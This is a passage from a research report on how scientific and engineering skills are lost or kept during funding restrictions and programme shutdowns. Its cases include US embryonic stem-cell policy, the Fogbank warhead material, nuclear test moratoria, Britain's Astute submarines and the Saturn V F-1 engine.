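Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) were more positive, concluding in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that, after a brief lag, the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American hESC research. They searched Scopus, a large database of scientific articles, and found 1,847 papers on hESC research published between 1999 and 2010. American scientists accounted for 34% of them, compared with 29% of papers on other stem cells in the same years and 34% of those on RNA interference.

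This is compatible with a large early fall because few hESC papers appeared early on. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 worldwide in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of their total. If Americans had published 20 more papers then, their share for the whole decade would have risen by less than one percentage point. American output could therefore have halved for three years without visibly changing the ten-year average.

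The two studies also measured different things. Furman and colleagues counted 442 American papers that had already cited the 16 core articles by the end of 2001. Most of these cannot have been hESC papers in the narrower sense, and they must have included reviews and related work on animals. Their count therefore reflects interest in the field as well as experiments on human embryonic cells.

Vakili and colleagues had almost no papers from before the policy, so they could not compare American research before and after it. They assumed that without the policy, the United States would have had about the same share of hESC research as of the other two fields. Nobody can check this assumption, though it is plausible for RNA interference, which Americans also pioneered.

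Disagreement remains about 2004 to 2007. Furman and colleagues still find an American shortfall in those years relative to RNA interference research, though not relative to other stem-cell research. The safest reading is that American research fell well behind until about 2003 and that any later gap was much smaller.

The policy did reduce the work it targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, separated papers on making new cell lines from other hESC papers. According to Vakili and colleagues, Moon and Cho found that Americans did about 6% worse in making lines than in the field overall. Fewer than 10% of hESC papers were about making lines, so the effect on the total was small.

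### Countries that restricted the work by law

Vakili and colleagues also looked at ten countries with stricter rules or strong cultural objections, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy. Together these countries published 28% of the papers on other stem cells and 25% of those on RNA interference, but only 11% of those on hESCs. Germany's share of hESC papers was half its share of papers on other stem cells. The US government restricted only its own funding, and American scientists had no such gap over the decade.

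German scientists could not make new stem-cell lines and could work only on those that laboratories abroad had made before 2002. Russo (2005), in *Follow the Money*, interviewed Oliver Brüstle, a stem-cell scientist at the University of Bonn, who found the rules suffocating. He said he thought about leaving Germany every day and that many of his colleagues felt the same, but he was still in Bonn at the time of the interview.

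The comparison suggests that legal restrictions hold a field back more than a limit on one source of money does, because private funders and rich universities cannot get around the law. The evidence is imperfect, because countries that restricted the work may also have had fewer scientists who wanted to do it, and some changed their rules during the decade.

### Proposition 71 and other state programmes

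States could still fund stem-cell research that the federal government refused to fund. On 2 November 2004, Californians voted by 59% to 41% for Proposition 71, which promised $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. This was about $300 million a year, more than ten times what the federal government was spending on hESC research.

California's new stem-cell institute received its money slowly because opponents challenged the measure in court and the state could not sell the bonds meant to pay for it. The institute made its first grants, worth about $12 million, in April 2006. In August, helped by a $150 million loan from the state treasury, it announced another $151.5 million.

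Other states offered much less. By October 2006 Connecticut had promised $100 million over ten years, and New Jersey, Illinois and Maryland had each promised between $15 million and $20 million. New Jersey made the first state research grants in December 2005. The national recovery was already under way in 2004, so state money cannot have started it, but may have sustained it.

It also changed where the research took place. Vakili and colleagues compared five states that began funding in 2005 or 2006 with states that never did. Output followed similar trends in both groups until about 2007, then rose quickly in the five states and fell in the others. California produced 30% of American hESC publications and Massachusetts 12%. Both states already had strong universities, but the timing suggests that state funding also increased their output.

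Louisiana and South Dakota, by contrast, restricted research on embryos, and Michigan had several laws that limited the field. Scientists in these states could escape the state restrictions by moving elsewhere in the country, which is far easier than emigrating.

### What scientists said about moving

In September and October 2005 Levine surveyed stem-cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes. He wrote to 1,033 people and received 365 usable replies, a response rate of 35%. For comparison, he surveyed biomedical scientists in less controversial fields the following January and received 1,029 replies, a rate of 27%.

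Among laboratory heads, 34% of the stem-cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% in the other fields. Far more of the postdocs and graduate students expected to move, but the fields differed little, at 73% in stem-cell research and 79% in the others. Many of these junior researchers were coming to the end of temporary posts anyway.

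Much of the gap between laboratory heads was probably not an effect of the federal limits. Only 48% of those in stem-cell research had tenure, compared with 72% in the other fields, and they were younger on average. Once Levine allowed for age, tenure and a few other differences, being a stem-cell scientist made no clear difference to how likely people were to leave. But working under restrictive state laws added about 1.1 points for stem-cell scientists on a ten-point scale of that likelihood, beyond the effect of such laws on scientists generally. Many of the people he surveyed studied adult stem cells, which the federal policy did not affect. Only about 35% had ever worked with human embryonic cells, though many more expected to.

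Levine also asked what would influence a decision to move. Laboratory heads most often named the strength of the network of collaborators as the most important factor (37%), while 35% of junior researchers chose the availability of tenure. Only 15% of laboratory heads and 11% of junior researchers put state funding for stem-cell research first. Levine concluded that a state with few stem-cell scientists should look after its best ones before trying to recruit, because losing one or two would make it harder to attract others.

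Scientists still reacted strongly when he asked them about a specific programme. New Jersey was then considering spending $380 million on buildings and grants. Researchers based elsewhere rated their interest in working there at 3.0 out of 10 on average without the funding and 6.9 with it. The question was hypothetical, and the legislature's lower house later rejected the larger plans, so nobody could see how many would have come.

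*State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (2012) found that permissive state policies strongly predicted where stem-cell scientists wanted to work. Among scientists who used or expected to use human embryonic cells, 89% put California in their top three states for research, compared with 47% of scientists in other fields. For Massachusetts, the figures were 62% and 27%. Both states were attractive to biologists anyway, but the difference between the two groups suggests that policy added to their appeal.

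### Who received job offers

Levine's *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006) used other answers from the same survey to study job offers, which are better evidence than plans because they show whether an employer wanted the person. *Hard Data* (2006), a blog post by California Stem Cell Report, quotes the main results. Over the previous year, heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as those in other fields to have received at least one job offer, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. California accounted for 34% of the offers to stem-cell scientists, compared with 11% of the offers to the others.

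The striking figure for foreign offers is based on few people. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* quotes Levine's own warning that there were too few to draw firm conclusions. Employers may also have wanted stem-cell scientists simply because the field was new and growing. Scientists who receive offers don't always leave, and many use them to negotiate a better deal at home.

*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that scientists preferred countries with permissive policies, but that China, despite its permissive policies, appealed mainly to those of Chinese origin. In Levine's 2005 survey, 21% of junior stem-cell scientists named another country as their first choice if they moved, compared with 7% in other fields. He attributed the difference mostly to the larger number of foreigners among the stem-cell scientists, rather than to federal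 policy.

### Where scientists moved between 1998 and 2008

Addresses on papers in MEDLINE, the US government's database of medical research, show where many of these scientists went. A search for "stem cell" and "human embry" in titles and abstracts identifies the hESC scientists, and other life scientists are the comparison group. A scientist counts as having moved if the city changes from one paper to the next.

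From 1998 to 2002, hESC scientists who moved were no more likely to go abroad than other life scientists who moved. The share of hESC movers who went abroad rose suddenly in 2003, then fell back, and after 2005 it was lower than among the other scientists. The rise fits a delayed reaction to the 2001 policy, since scientists need time to find a post and publish from a new address. But the margins of error overlap with those for other life scientists, so a few chance moves could have produced the rise.

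The change in moves to California was larger. Of the hESC scientists outside California who moved to another city, about 5% went to California in 2003 and 12% in 2006. The share then returned to about 7%, the normal rate for life scientists. hESC scientists already in California also became less likely to leave. Most of the increase came before the state had paid out much money, so people seem to have moved because of the funding California had promised. Universities there had started recruiting within days of the vote.

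These percentages cover only people who moved, which makes the pattern look neater than it is. If more movers go abroad in one year, the share going to California falls even if the number going there stays the same. This could explain some of the contrast between 2003 and 2006.

The data's definition of an hESC scientist is a bigger problem. Someone counts as one from three years before publishing a paper on the subject. A biologist who moved to California in 2006 and first published on human embryonic cells in 2008 would therefore count as an hESC scientist who had moved, even if they took up the subject because of the new job. California may have attracted new people to the field as well as existing specialists. Scientists who wanted to enter the field in 2001 but chose something safer would not appear in the data.

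Many hESC scientists also had little reason to move. They were already more likely than other life scientists to work in states that supported the research, and those who did were less likely to leave. The federal limits applied equally in every state, but a scientist at Stanford or Harvard had a better chance of replacing the money without moving.

### Reprogrammed cells and the end of the limits

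In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, and researchers did the same with human cells a year later. Making these induced pluripotent stem cells does not require an embryo, so the federal government could fund the work. Laboratories that knew how to keep embryonic stem cells alive and turn them into nerve or heart cells could use much of the same skill with the new cells.

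Induced pluripotent stem cells gave American stem-cell scientists an alternative that they could not have planned for in 2001. A scientist who switched to them would look like a loss in a count of hESC papers, but would still be using most of their expertise. The number who switched because of the funding limits is unknown, and many would have switched anyway, because the new cells were easier to obtain and could come from a patient's own body. The discovery came too late to explain the recovery that began in 2004.

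President Obama lifted the limits on 9 March 2009, and the NIH approved the first new lines that December. The older ban on using federal money to destroy embryos remained. In August 2010 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, ruled that the new policy probably violated this ban and stopped federal funding for hESC research. Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells were among those who brought the case, according to *Expand and Regularize Funding for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. An appeals court put the order on hold. The halt lasted from late August to early September, according to Georgia Tech's *US stem cell research harmed by uncertainty* (2011).

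In November 2010 Levine asked 370 American stem-cell scientists how the halt and the continuing court case had affected them. According to the news service California Healthline, 50 said they were delaying plans for embryonic stem-cell research, 34 said they were shifting away from it, and 44 said uncertainty was hindering further work. The 34 are 9% of those surveyed, which is a lot for an interruption of a few weeks, though some may only have been describing plans. The share was probably higher among scientists who used embryonic cells, since the survey also included people who did not.

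*Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (Cell Press, 2011) reports that scientists were more likely to say the continuing uncertainty had substantially affected their plans than to say the halt itself had. Some had put off hiring people or starting projects. A laboratory can survive a few weeks without a grant payment, but it is hard to offer someone a three-year job when a judge might stop the funding again. Pedersen had left nine years earlier because of the same concern.

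That uncertainty returned in 2026. On 23 January the NIH announced that it wanted to know whether induced pluripotent and adult stem cells could replace embryonic ones in the research it funded, and it stopped reviewing new embryonic lines in the meantime (NIH, 2026). Its register already had 503 approved lines, far more than the 21 available to scientists under Bush (Progress Educational Trust, *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*). In April a federation of American biology societies asked the NIH to resume approvals (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). Ten days later 23 members of Congress urged it to stop using embryonic stem cells and rely on the newer methods (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research*).

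## Skills lost and kept when nuclear weapons, submarine and rocket programmes stopped

Specialists in nuclear weapons, submarines or rockets often have nowhere else to practise their skills, whereas American stem-cell scientists who changed topic after 2001 could usually keep practising their techniques on other kinds of cell. If a government closes the plant that makes a material, or goes almost twenty years without designing a submarine, the people who knew how to do the work retire or find other jobs. Some or all of the documents remain, so a later attempt to restart the work shows how useful they are without those people.

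### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. The United States made it in the 1980s and closed the plant in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, started a programme to refurbish the W76 and keep it in service for another 20 to 30 years, which required new Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit of the agency's refurbishment programmes, reports that the agency had kept few records of the process, that almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left, and that only a small pilot line remained of the plant.

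The NNSA listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which would give staff about two years to relearn the process. In the meantime, they would practise on the pilot line while other staff looked for a substitute that was easier to make.

The new plant, the site's first new manufacturing building in 30 years, opened about a year late because the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The agency stopped work on the pilot line in 2003, when it moved the money to other warheads, and never did as much there as it had intended. It also dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its own report on an earlier refurbishment had warned against this assumption.

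In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority for all its laboratories and factories but could not fix it in time. The first refurbished warhead was completed in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million. The NNSA spent about $22 million of this on the production problems and $23 million on developing a substitute after all. The remaining $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

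Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead's nuclear components, later explained the failure in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The explanation, which Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also summarises, was that the old process had left in an impurity the material needed, and the new process removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s got good results by repeating the same process with the same equipment, and do not seem to have known that the impurity mattered. They therefore could not have written this down, and interviewing them before they retired might not have helped.

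This case is easy to exaggerate. The $69 million was about 2% of the $3.1 billion the agency expected the whole W76 refurbishment to cost. GAO also noted that the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead, so the agency might have relearned the process in time if it had finished the building on schedule. Nuclear Watch New Mexico argues that the agency only needed to take the restart seriously, and complains that others had used Fogbank to argue for new warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly rejected a journalist's claim that the delay revealed a wider technical decline. Both groups want fewer nuclear weapons, but the audit largely supports their arguments.

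Another material in the audit is a clearer example of permanent loss. The agency needed it to refurbish the B61 bomb but no longer made it, a gap that leftover stock had hidden. The agency spent $11 million trying to develop a better material and failed. It was able to reuse old material instead because the military dropped an outdated requirement and because the agency was dismantling other bombs that contained some.

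### Whether nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that governments could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting the skills behind them die out (the argument is reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*). They accepted that the physics is recorded in too many places to erase. But they thought weapons design also relied on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. If nobody designed or built a weapon for about two generations, this knowledge might disappear, and anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them instead of following the old instructions.

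According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos, the wartime project to build the first nuclear bombs, because its task would be too easy. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Within three years it had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because the physicists had underestimated the engineering.

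MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories, who said that designers relied on a feel for what would work, which they developed by comparing their predictions with test results. One experienced designer tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't. A new designer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and no more than eighty at the peak in the 1970s.

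Factory workers had tacit knowledge too. However detailed the specifications were, they left gaps, and individual workers learned how to fill them.

If documents were enough to build the bomb, countries that had them and developed it after the United States should have been much faster than the Americans. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled the dates in the table.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Had designers from an earlier programme | Tried to copy an earlier design |
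|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to staff his design centre, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said that his scientists still had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

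Britain had more help, since over twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and some of them wrote a manual from memory. Plans from 1944 allowed for fewer than 400 staff in all of Britain's atomic research. By 1952 it employed more than 5,000, including over 1,000 on weapons, and the bomb they built differed from the American one they had set out to copy. According to American officials, Pakistan received a proven Chinese design and still took several years to master it.

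### Objections to the uninvention argument

The dates in the table are weak evidence that designers in the slower programmes lacked tacit knowledge. Each of these countries also had to produce its own nuclear material, which took far more money and people than designing the weapon did. Britain also had fewer resources than the United States.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the first test in every country after the United States appears to have succeeded, which counts against the theory that the skills are hard to transfer. The failures came at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose first three tests, in 1953 and 1954, went badly. Its staff could read Los Alamos's documents but had poor relations with the people there. These failures are weaker evidence that tacit knowledge matters than they first appear, because Livermore had deliberately tried something different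 from Los Alamos and may have failed through ambition rather than inexperience.

The interviews have a different weakness, because many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a reason to say that documents and computer models were no substitute for experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. They say the same of the computing specialists, who had the most to gain from claiming that their programs were sufficient. This reply is fairly convincing, but it does not show how much of the knowledge would be hard to recover.

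Modern equipment does not seem to have replaced much of the old skill. From the mid-1970s Iraq spent heavily on a nuclear weapons programme and bought machinery and software from Western companies, but it still had no bomb by 1991. A shortage of skilled people held the programme back, as did an Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981.

MacKenzie and Spinardi raised the most serious objections themselves. Anyone starting again would know that the task was possible, which the first designers did not, and would waste less effort on approaches that fail. They could also recruit people with relevant experience from civilian industry. And MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a country content with a crude weapon would need much less skill.

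They therefore expected lost skills to slow rearmament, perhaps by enough for other countries to notice, but did not claim that it would become impossible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with the dismantling of institutions and facilities. Fogbank is consistent with this, because the United States did manage to make the material again, though it took longer and cost more than planned.

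### Keeping weapons designers after testing stopped in 1992

American weapons designers had already worked through one long break in testing, a voluntary halt that began in 1958 and lasted about three years. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that designers came to trust their computer programs more during the halt, especially after some senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in service. The mistake may have predated the halt, but without tests nobody had caught it.

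The United States ended underground nuclear testing in 1992, and Congress soon required the Energy Department to maintain the weapons without it, which led to the Stockpile Stewardship programme. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, the weapons laboratories received some of the world's most powerful supercomputers to simulate tests, and permission to continue underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The computers and experiments improved the laboratories' understanding of the physics and helped them recruit and train a new generation of weapons scientists.

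Stockpile Stewardship worked much like retention funding. Unlike the staff of the cancelled collider in Texas, the weapons designers still had an essential job, because somebody had to decide whether ageing warheads were safe and would work.

The cost of keeping these skills is hard to establish. The NNSA estimated that it had spent about $2.1 billion on refurbishing weapons between 2003 and 2008, but told GAO that it did not have complete figures. That sum also excludes the simulation and experiments that are part of stewardship. Estimates for even a single warhead, the W76, are hard to use because the agency kept changing both the number of warheads and the expenses it counted. Its figure rose from $2.1 billion in 2004 to $6.2 billion in 2005, then fell to $2.7 billion in 2006.

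The programme could not stop experienced designers from growing old. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that Linton Brooks, then head of the NNSA, said in 2005 that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit in one bus. Most of them could have retired the next day. The small number is less alarming than it sounds, since one bus would also have held most of the good designers of the late 1980s. The greater worry was that their successors could not gain the same experience. They could learn from the older designers and from simulations, but could not test a weapon they had designed.

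Assessments of the programme's results are mixed. GAO found that the agency had finished refurbishing the B61 on time, but only after the government cut the number of bombs by about two thirds. Each one cost almost twice as much as planned, and the refurbished bombs did not meet all the programme's objectives. GAO blamed poor management more than missing skills, but it questioned whether the agency could design a new weapon that the military would trust without a test.

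There is also no independent way to check the designers' judgement. The Institute for Advanced Study article reports that, according to senior managers, confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on that judgement. The people whose skills might have declined are therefore the ones who certify the weapons. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former staff to discuss its future, and one of them feared that too many people would be willing to certify weapons on little or no data. Alignment researchers could face the same difficulty in an AI pause if they were allowed to develop new methods but not to test them on more capable models.

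Stewardship has at least kept the institutions and a line of teachers and students going, which is far more than remained of the group that made Fogbank. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves and teaches weapons knowledge 34 years after testing ended, including through a research centre and a new approach to teaching.

### Britain's Astute submarines

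Britain lost part of its ability to design nuclear submarines without deciding to give it up. The government ordered the Astute class in 1997, almost twenty years after the previous class, the Vanguard, was designed. In a 2011 study for the Ministry of Defence, the American research organisation RAND reported that by 2009 the programme was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price, and the first submarine was 57 months late.

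Employment at the Barrow shipyard, which had built most of the country's nuclear submarines, had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard had taken on surface ships to fill the gap. These kept some people employed, but they were much simpler than submarines and competed with Astute for the few remaining designers. Many suppliers had left the business when orders stopped, so parts the designers had planned to reuse were no longer available. The ministry had also lost expertise, and had only four people at the yard for Astute, compared with 50 during the Vanguard programme.

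Barrow's older drawings contained little detail, and craftsmen used their experience to decide how to build from them, so an archive of those drawings would have left out much of what the craftsmen knew. When new design software produced drawings that specified the steps to follow, the yard lost time while the workers got used to them and the designers adapted them to the workers.

In 2003 Britain turned to Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers helped, roughly a dozen of them in Barrow and the rest from the United States. They set up the design software, started producing the detailed drawings and taught the yard's staff newer construction methods. One of them eventually took charge of the whole project at Barrow.

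The gap cannot explain all of the delay. RAND also blames an unrealistically low price, a main contractor that had never designed a submarine, and software that officials had wrongly expected to save money. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years. Some of these problems were related to the gap, since a ministry with more experienced staff might have noticed that the price was too low. But RAND does not estimate how much of the 57-month delay was due to lost skills.

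RAND advises governments to include the cost of rebuilding skills in their plans. It does not conclude that they should always avoid such gaps, because keeping a design team busy is expensive too. The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) recommends that submarine builders record both good and bad lessons and use them in later programmes. It adds that people need to know the circumstances of the earlier programme, because not every lesson will apply to the next one.

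### The Saturn V's F-1 engine

NASA kept the design documents for the F-1, the main engine of the Saturn V rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. During an earlier plan to return to the Moon, the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, worked out that bringing the engine back into service would cost a lot. The popular story that NASA lost or destroyed the Saturn V blueprints and could not build another rocket is therefore misleading about the F-1. The Space Review calls the story partly true but too simple.

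The documents were incomplete in a less obvious way, because nobody had recorded the quirks of each engine. Engineers in the 1960s repeatedly tested and changed their designs in a great hurry, and workers then built each engine by hand. After the layoffs at the end of Apollo, much of the knowledge needed to build a working engine from the drawings fell out of use.

The engines themselves survived, however. NASA engineers took parts from old F-1s, some of which had been in museums, and fired them at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama in January 2013. collectSPACE's *Blast from the past* (2013) reports that a component about 40 years old ran for 20 seconds. Engineers can measure and test an old part to learn things that the drawings leave out. But running an old part is much easier than making a new one, and the test did not show that anyone could restart production.

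### Which kinds of knowledge decay fastest

These cases give only a rough idea of how quickly knowledge disappears. They show how long a programme had been idle when someone tried to restart it, but the skill may have been lost years earlier. They are also biased towards failure, because auditors rarely write at length about a part that a factory remade without trouble. For example, the W76 refurbishment involved many components, but Fogbank is the one that became famous.

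The working relationships between designers, builders and suppliers seem to be lost first. They depend on steady orders, and Barrow's suppliers moved on when the orders stopped, even though many of the people involved must still have known their trades. Experts can also quickly become less able to tell whether their judgement is still sound. This happened within about three years of the 1958 halt in nuclear testing, while most of the experts were still in their jobs.

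Hands-on skill probably lasts longer in people than in their organisation, which loses it as soon as they leave. The skill needed to make Fogbank was lost within a decade or two. Designers can keep their judgement for a whole career if they stay, as many American weapons designers did, but they can pass on only part of it to successors who never test a complete design. Documents and old hardware can last for many decades, and the knowledge that something is possible hardly fades at all.

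Lost skills were easier to recover when another organisation had kept using them. Britain could borrow 100 people from a company that had never stopped designing submarines. The NNSA had no other Fogbank plant to learn from, so its staff had to work out for themselves why the old plant's process had worked.

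## What the cases have in common and where they differ

American weapons designers kept much of their skill after 1992 because the government kept paying them to use it, while nobody did this for the people who made Fogbank. But the two groups also differed in how rare their skills were and what other work they could do, so money may not be the whole explanation. Comparing all eight cases gives a better chance of separating these causes, although many of the facts are missing.

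The fullest figures are for Apollo and Russia. Of the 351 people in Ware's survey who had left an aerospace job, 191 were working outside aerospace and 101 had no job. The other 59, or 17%, had presumably found aerospace work again. For Russia, Shiltsev (2025) estimates in *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* that about half of all researchers left science in the 1990s and 2000s, 45% stayed active and 5% emigrated for good.

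Shiltsev's emigration figure of 5% may be too high. He equates it with 15,000 to 20,000 people, which implies that Russia started with only 300,000 to 400,000 researchers. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite an estimate of nearly 1 million scientists and engineers in 1991. The same number of emigrants would be about 2% of that total.

In the table, "good" evidence includes a comparison group, "fair" evidence comes from surveys or official records without one, and "poor" evidence is mostly individual accounts. Short grant gaps and the two kinds of biology moratorium have their own rows. Empty cells mark outcomes that nobody appears to have measured.

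| Case | Type of shock | Length | Left the field | Moved abroad | Evidence of return | Retention funding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo engineers | Funding, whole field | Over 10 years | 54% in other work, 29% jobless | Probably few | 63 of 138 accepted aerospace offers | None | Fair |
| British AI researchers | Funding, whole field | About 10 years | | A few known cases | | | Poor |
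| Russian scientists | Funding, whole country | About 8 years of decline | About 50% | 2% to 5% | Isolated cases by 2001 | Soros grants | Fair; good on grants |
| Super Collider physicists | One project cancelled | Permanent | 32% in other work, 28% jobless | At least one | | Proposed, never paid | Fair |
| US grant gaps | Funding, single laboratories | Over 30 days | 3 extra per 100 not working in the US | About half of those 3 | | | Good |
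| US cuts of 2025–26 | Funding, many fields | Since January 2025 | | No national count | | | Poor so far |
| Recombinant DNA | Restriction | 6 or 7 months each | None known | A few | | | Poor |
| Gain-of-function | Restriction | 1 year; 38 months; 18 months so far | | | Two leading researchers resumed | | Poor |
| US stem-cell scientists | Restriction on federal money | 7½ years | | Few | | Private and state grants | Good on papers, poor on people |
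| Weapons, submarines and rockets | Projects stopped | Roughly 10 to 40 years | Nearly all Fogbank staff | | | For weapons designers | Fair |

### Leaving the field or leaving the country

One might expect displaced researchers to leave their field more often than their country, unless a foreign employer is hiring. In the Apollo, Super Collider and Russian cases, more did leave their field than their country. *International scientific migrations* reports that about 1 in 20 of the specialists who left Russian science in the early 1990s emigrated. Shiltsev's percentages and an estimate that Dezhina and Graham cite both imply about 1 in 11. All three figures may come from the same few Russian studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

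The cases give less support to the part about foreign employers. Western universities hired Russian scientists throughout the 1990s, but far more people left science than left Russia. Few American stem-cell scientists went abroad either, although other countries allowed their work.

Foreign demand seems to have more effect on who emigrates. About 40% of Russia's emigrant scientists came from physics and related fields, by Shiltsev's estimate, and many already knew colleagues abroad through joint experiments. Most moved in stages, with about three temporary visits for every permanent move, so physicists could try out a foreign laboratory before giving up their job at home. NASA was similarly selective when it hired about 30 of the 14,000 people Avro had dismissed.

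Two rows of the table don't fit the pattern. Grant gaps led about as many people to leave the country as to stay and be out of work, probably because many postdocs were foreign. More British AI researchers are known to have emigrated than to have given up research, but that difference could easily come from the interviews, which over-represent people who stayed in research.

### Junior researchers and people with few contacts

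Junior researchers in university laboratories were the most at risk. Tham and colleagues found that gaps in grant funding pushed out trainees but not professors, and at Edinburgh most of the permanent AI staff kept their posts. In 2025 the NIH funded fewer early-career researchers than in any similar period since 2016, according to ITIF. Contacts mattered too, since stem-cell research recovered faster at elite American universities and among scientists with foreign partners.

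In aerospace, by contrast, older workers had more trouble finding new jobs. The Los Angeles Times reported that 42% of laid-off workers over 55 were jobless for at least 27 weeks during California's slump of the early 1990s. Twenty years earlier, 77 of Ware's 389 respondents had named age discrimination as an obstacle to finding work outside the industry. Young engineers found new careers more easily but were less willing to return to aerospace.

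Job security probably explains this difference better than age does. A senior professor usually has a permanent post, while a senior engineer at a contractor could be dismissed as suddenly as a junior one and had more trouble finding another job.

In Russia, the best-connected scientists were among the first to emigrate. According to Times Higher Education (2016), almost half of the 80 speakers at the 1986 International Congress of Mathematicians came from the Soviet Union, while only 5 of the 170 invited in 2010 worked at Russian universities. The comparison exaggerates Russia's loss because the Soviet total included the other republics, but it fits the evidence that the emigrants had been more productive than those who stayed. The emigrants continued to work in science abroad, while scientists without strong reputations were more likely to leave research altogether.

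### Other money at home

Of the things that make researchers less likely to leave, other funding at home has the strongest support. Tham and colleagues found no effect on staff when a laboratory had several R01 grants and only one lapsed. All R01s come from the NIH, so this is evidence for the value of a second grant more than a second funder. The stem-cell case is better evidence on separate funders, because donors and states paid for work that the federal government would not fund.

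Grants matter more when scientists have little other money, as in Russia. Studies of research grants in rich countries usually find small effects, which Ganguli attributes to how easily scientists there can find another grant. The Soros grants in Russia had much larger effects, mainly outside Moscow. Apollo also fits this pattern, since the industry's other customers cut back at the same time as NASA.

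The main exception is Soros's extra grants for leading scientists' teams, which seem to have made the leaders slightly more likely to emigrate. A short grant also can't replace a decade of salary, though it can help someone through a crisis. Ganguli's estimate of the extra papers from the $500 grants peaked in 1999 and 2000, and by 2005 and 2006 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Other funders can also cause researchers to move within a country. California's stem-cell funding may have kept scientists in the United States while drawing some of them away from other states. Other funders cannot help where the law forbids the work itself, as in Germany.

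### Waiting for an end date

People seem likely to wait out an interruption if they expect it to end soon. During the recombinant DNA halt of 1974, biologists knew that a conference would reconsider the halt within months, and hardly anyone left. Tom Maniatis's move is also consistent with this, since he took a job in California after Cambridge extended its ban. During the stem-cell court case of 2010, scientists complained more about not knowing what would happen next than about the halt itself.

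But many people waited without a date for when their work could resume. GAO found that Apollo engineers held out for a recall. Most stem-cell scientists apparently stayed in the country for more than seven years under limits with no fixed end. The two best-known bird-flu researchers stayed in their field even though official deadlines slipped repeatedly.

The grant gaps are stronger evidence against the explanation, because some staff left for good even though the money eventually arrived. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that most of the damage happened early. A postdoc whose pay has stopped still has to pay rent, even if the professor is confident that a renewal will arrive in two months.

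A believable end date probably helps only people who have an income in the meantime. Biologists under the moratoria mostly kept their salaries and could do other experiments, so we can't tell whether they stayed because of the date or the pay. The kind of job available afterward also matters, since Ware's respondents most often set permanent work as their condition for returning.

### Work that needs one large facility

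The Super Collider seems to show that people scatter quickly when their work depends on a single site. Its last physicist left about 20 months after the project was cancelled, whereas British AI researchers could carry on in psychology or computing departments. Fogbank fits this pattern too, because its makers had nowhere else to practise once the plant closed.

Hiring limits can have the same effect, however. Electronics research doesn't depend on one building the way collider physics depends on a tunnel, but when NASA closed its Electronics Research Center, most of the staff had to look for work outside the agency. NASA's budget was falling and its employee numbers were capped, so it could find other places for at most a tenth of them, according to its own history of the closure.

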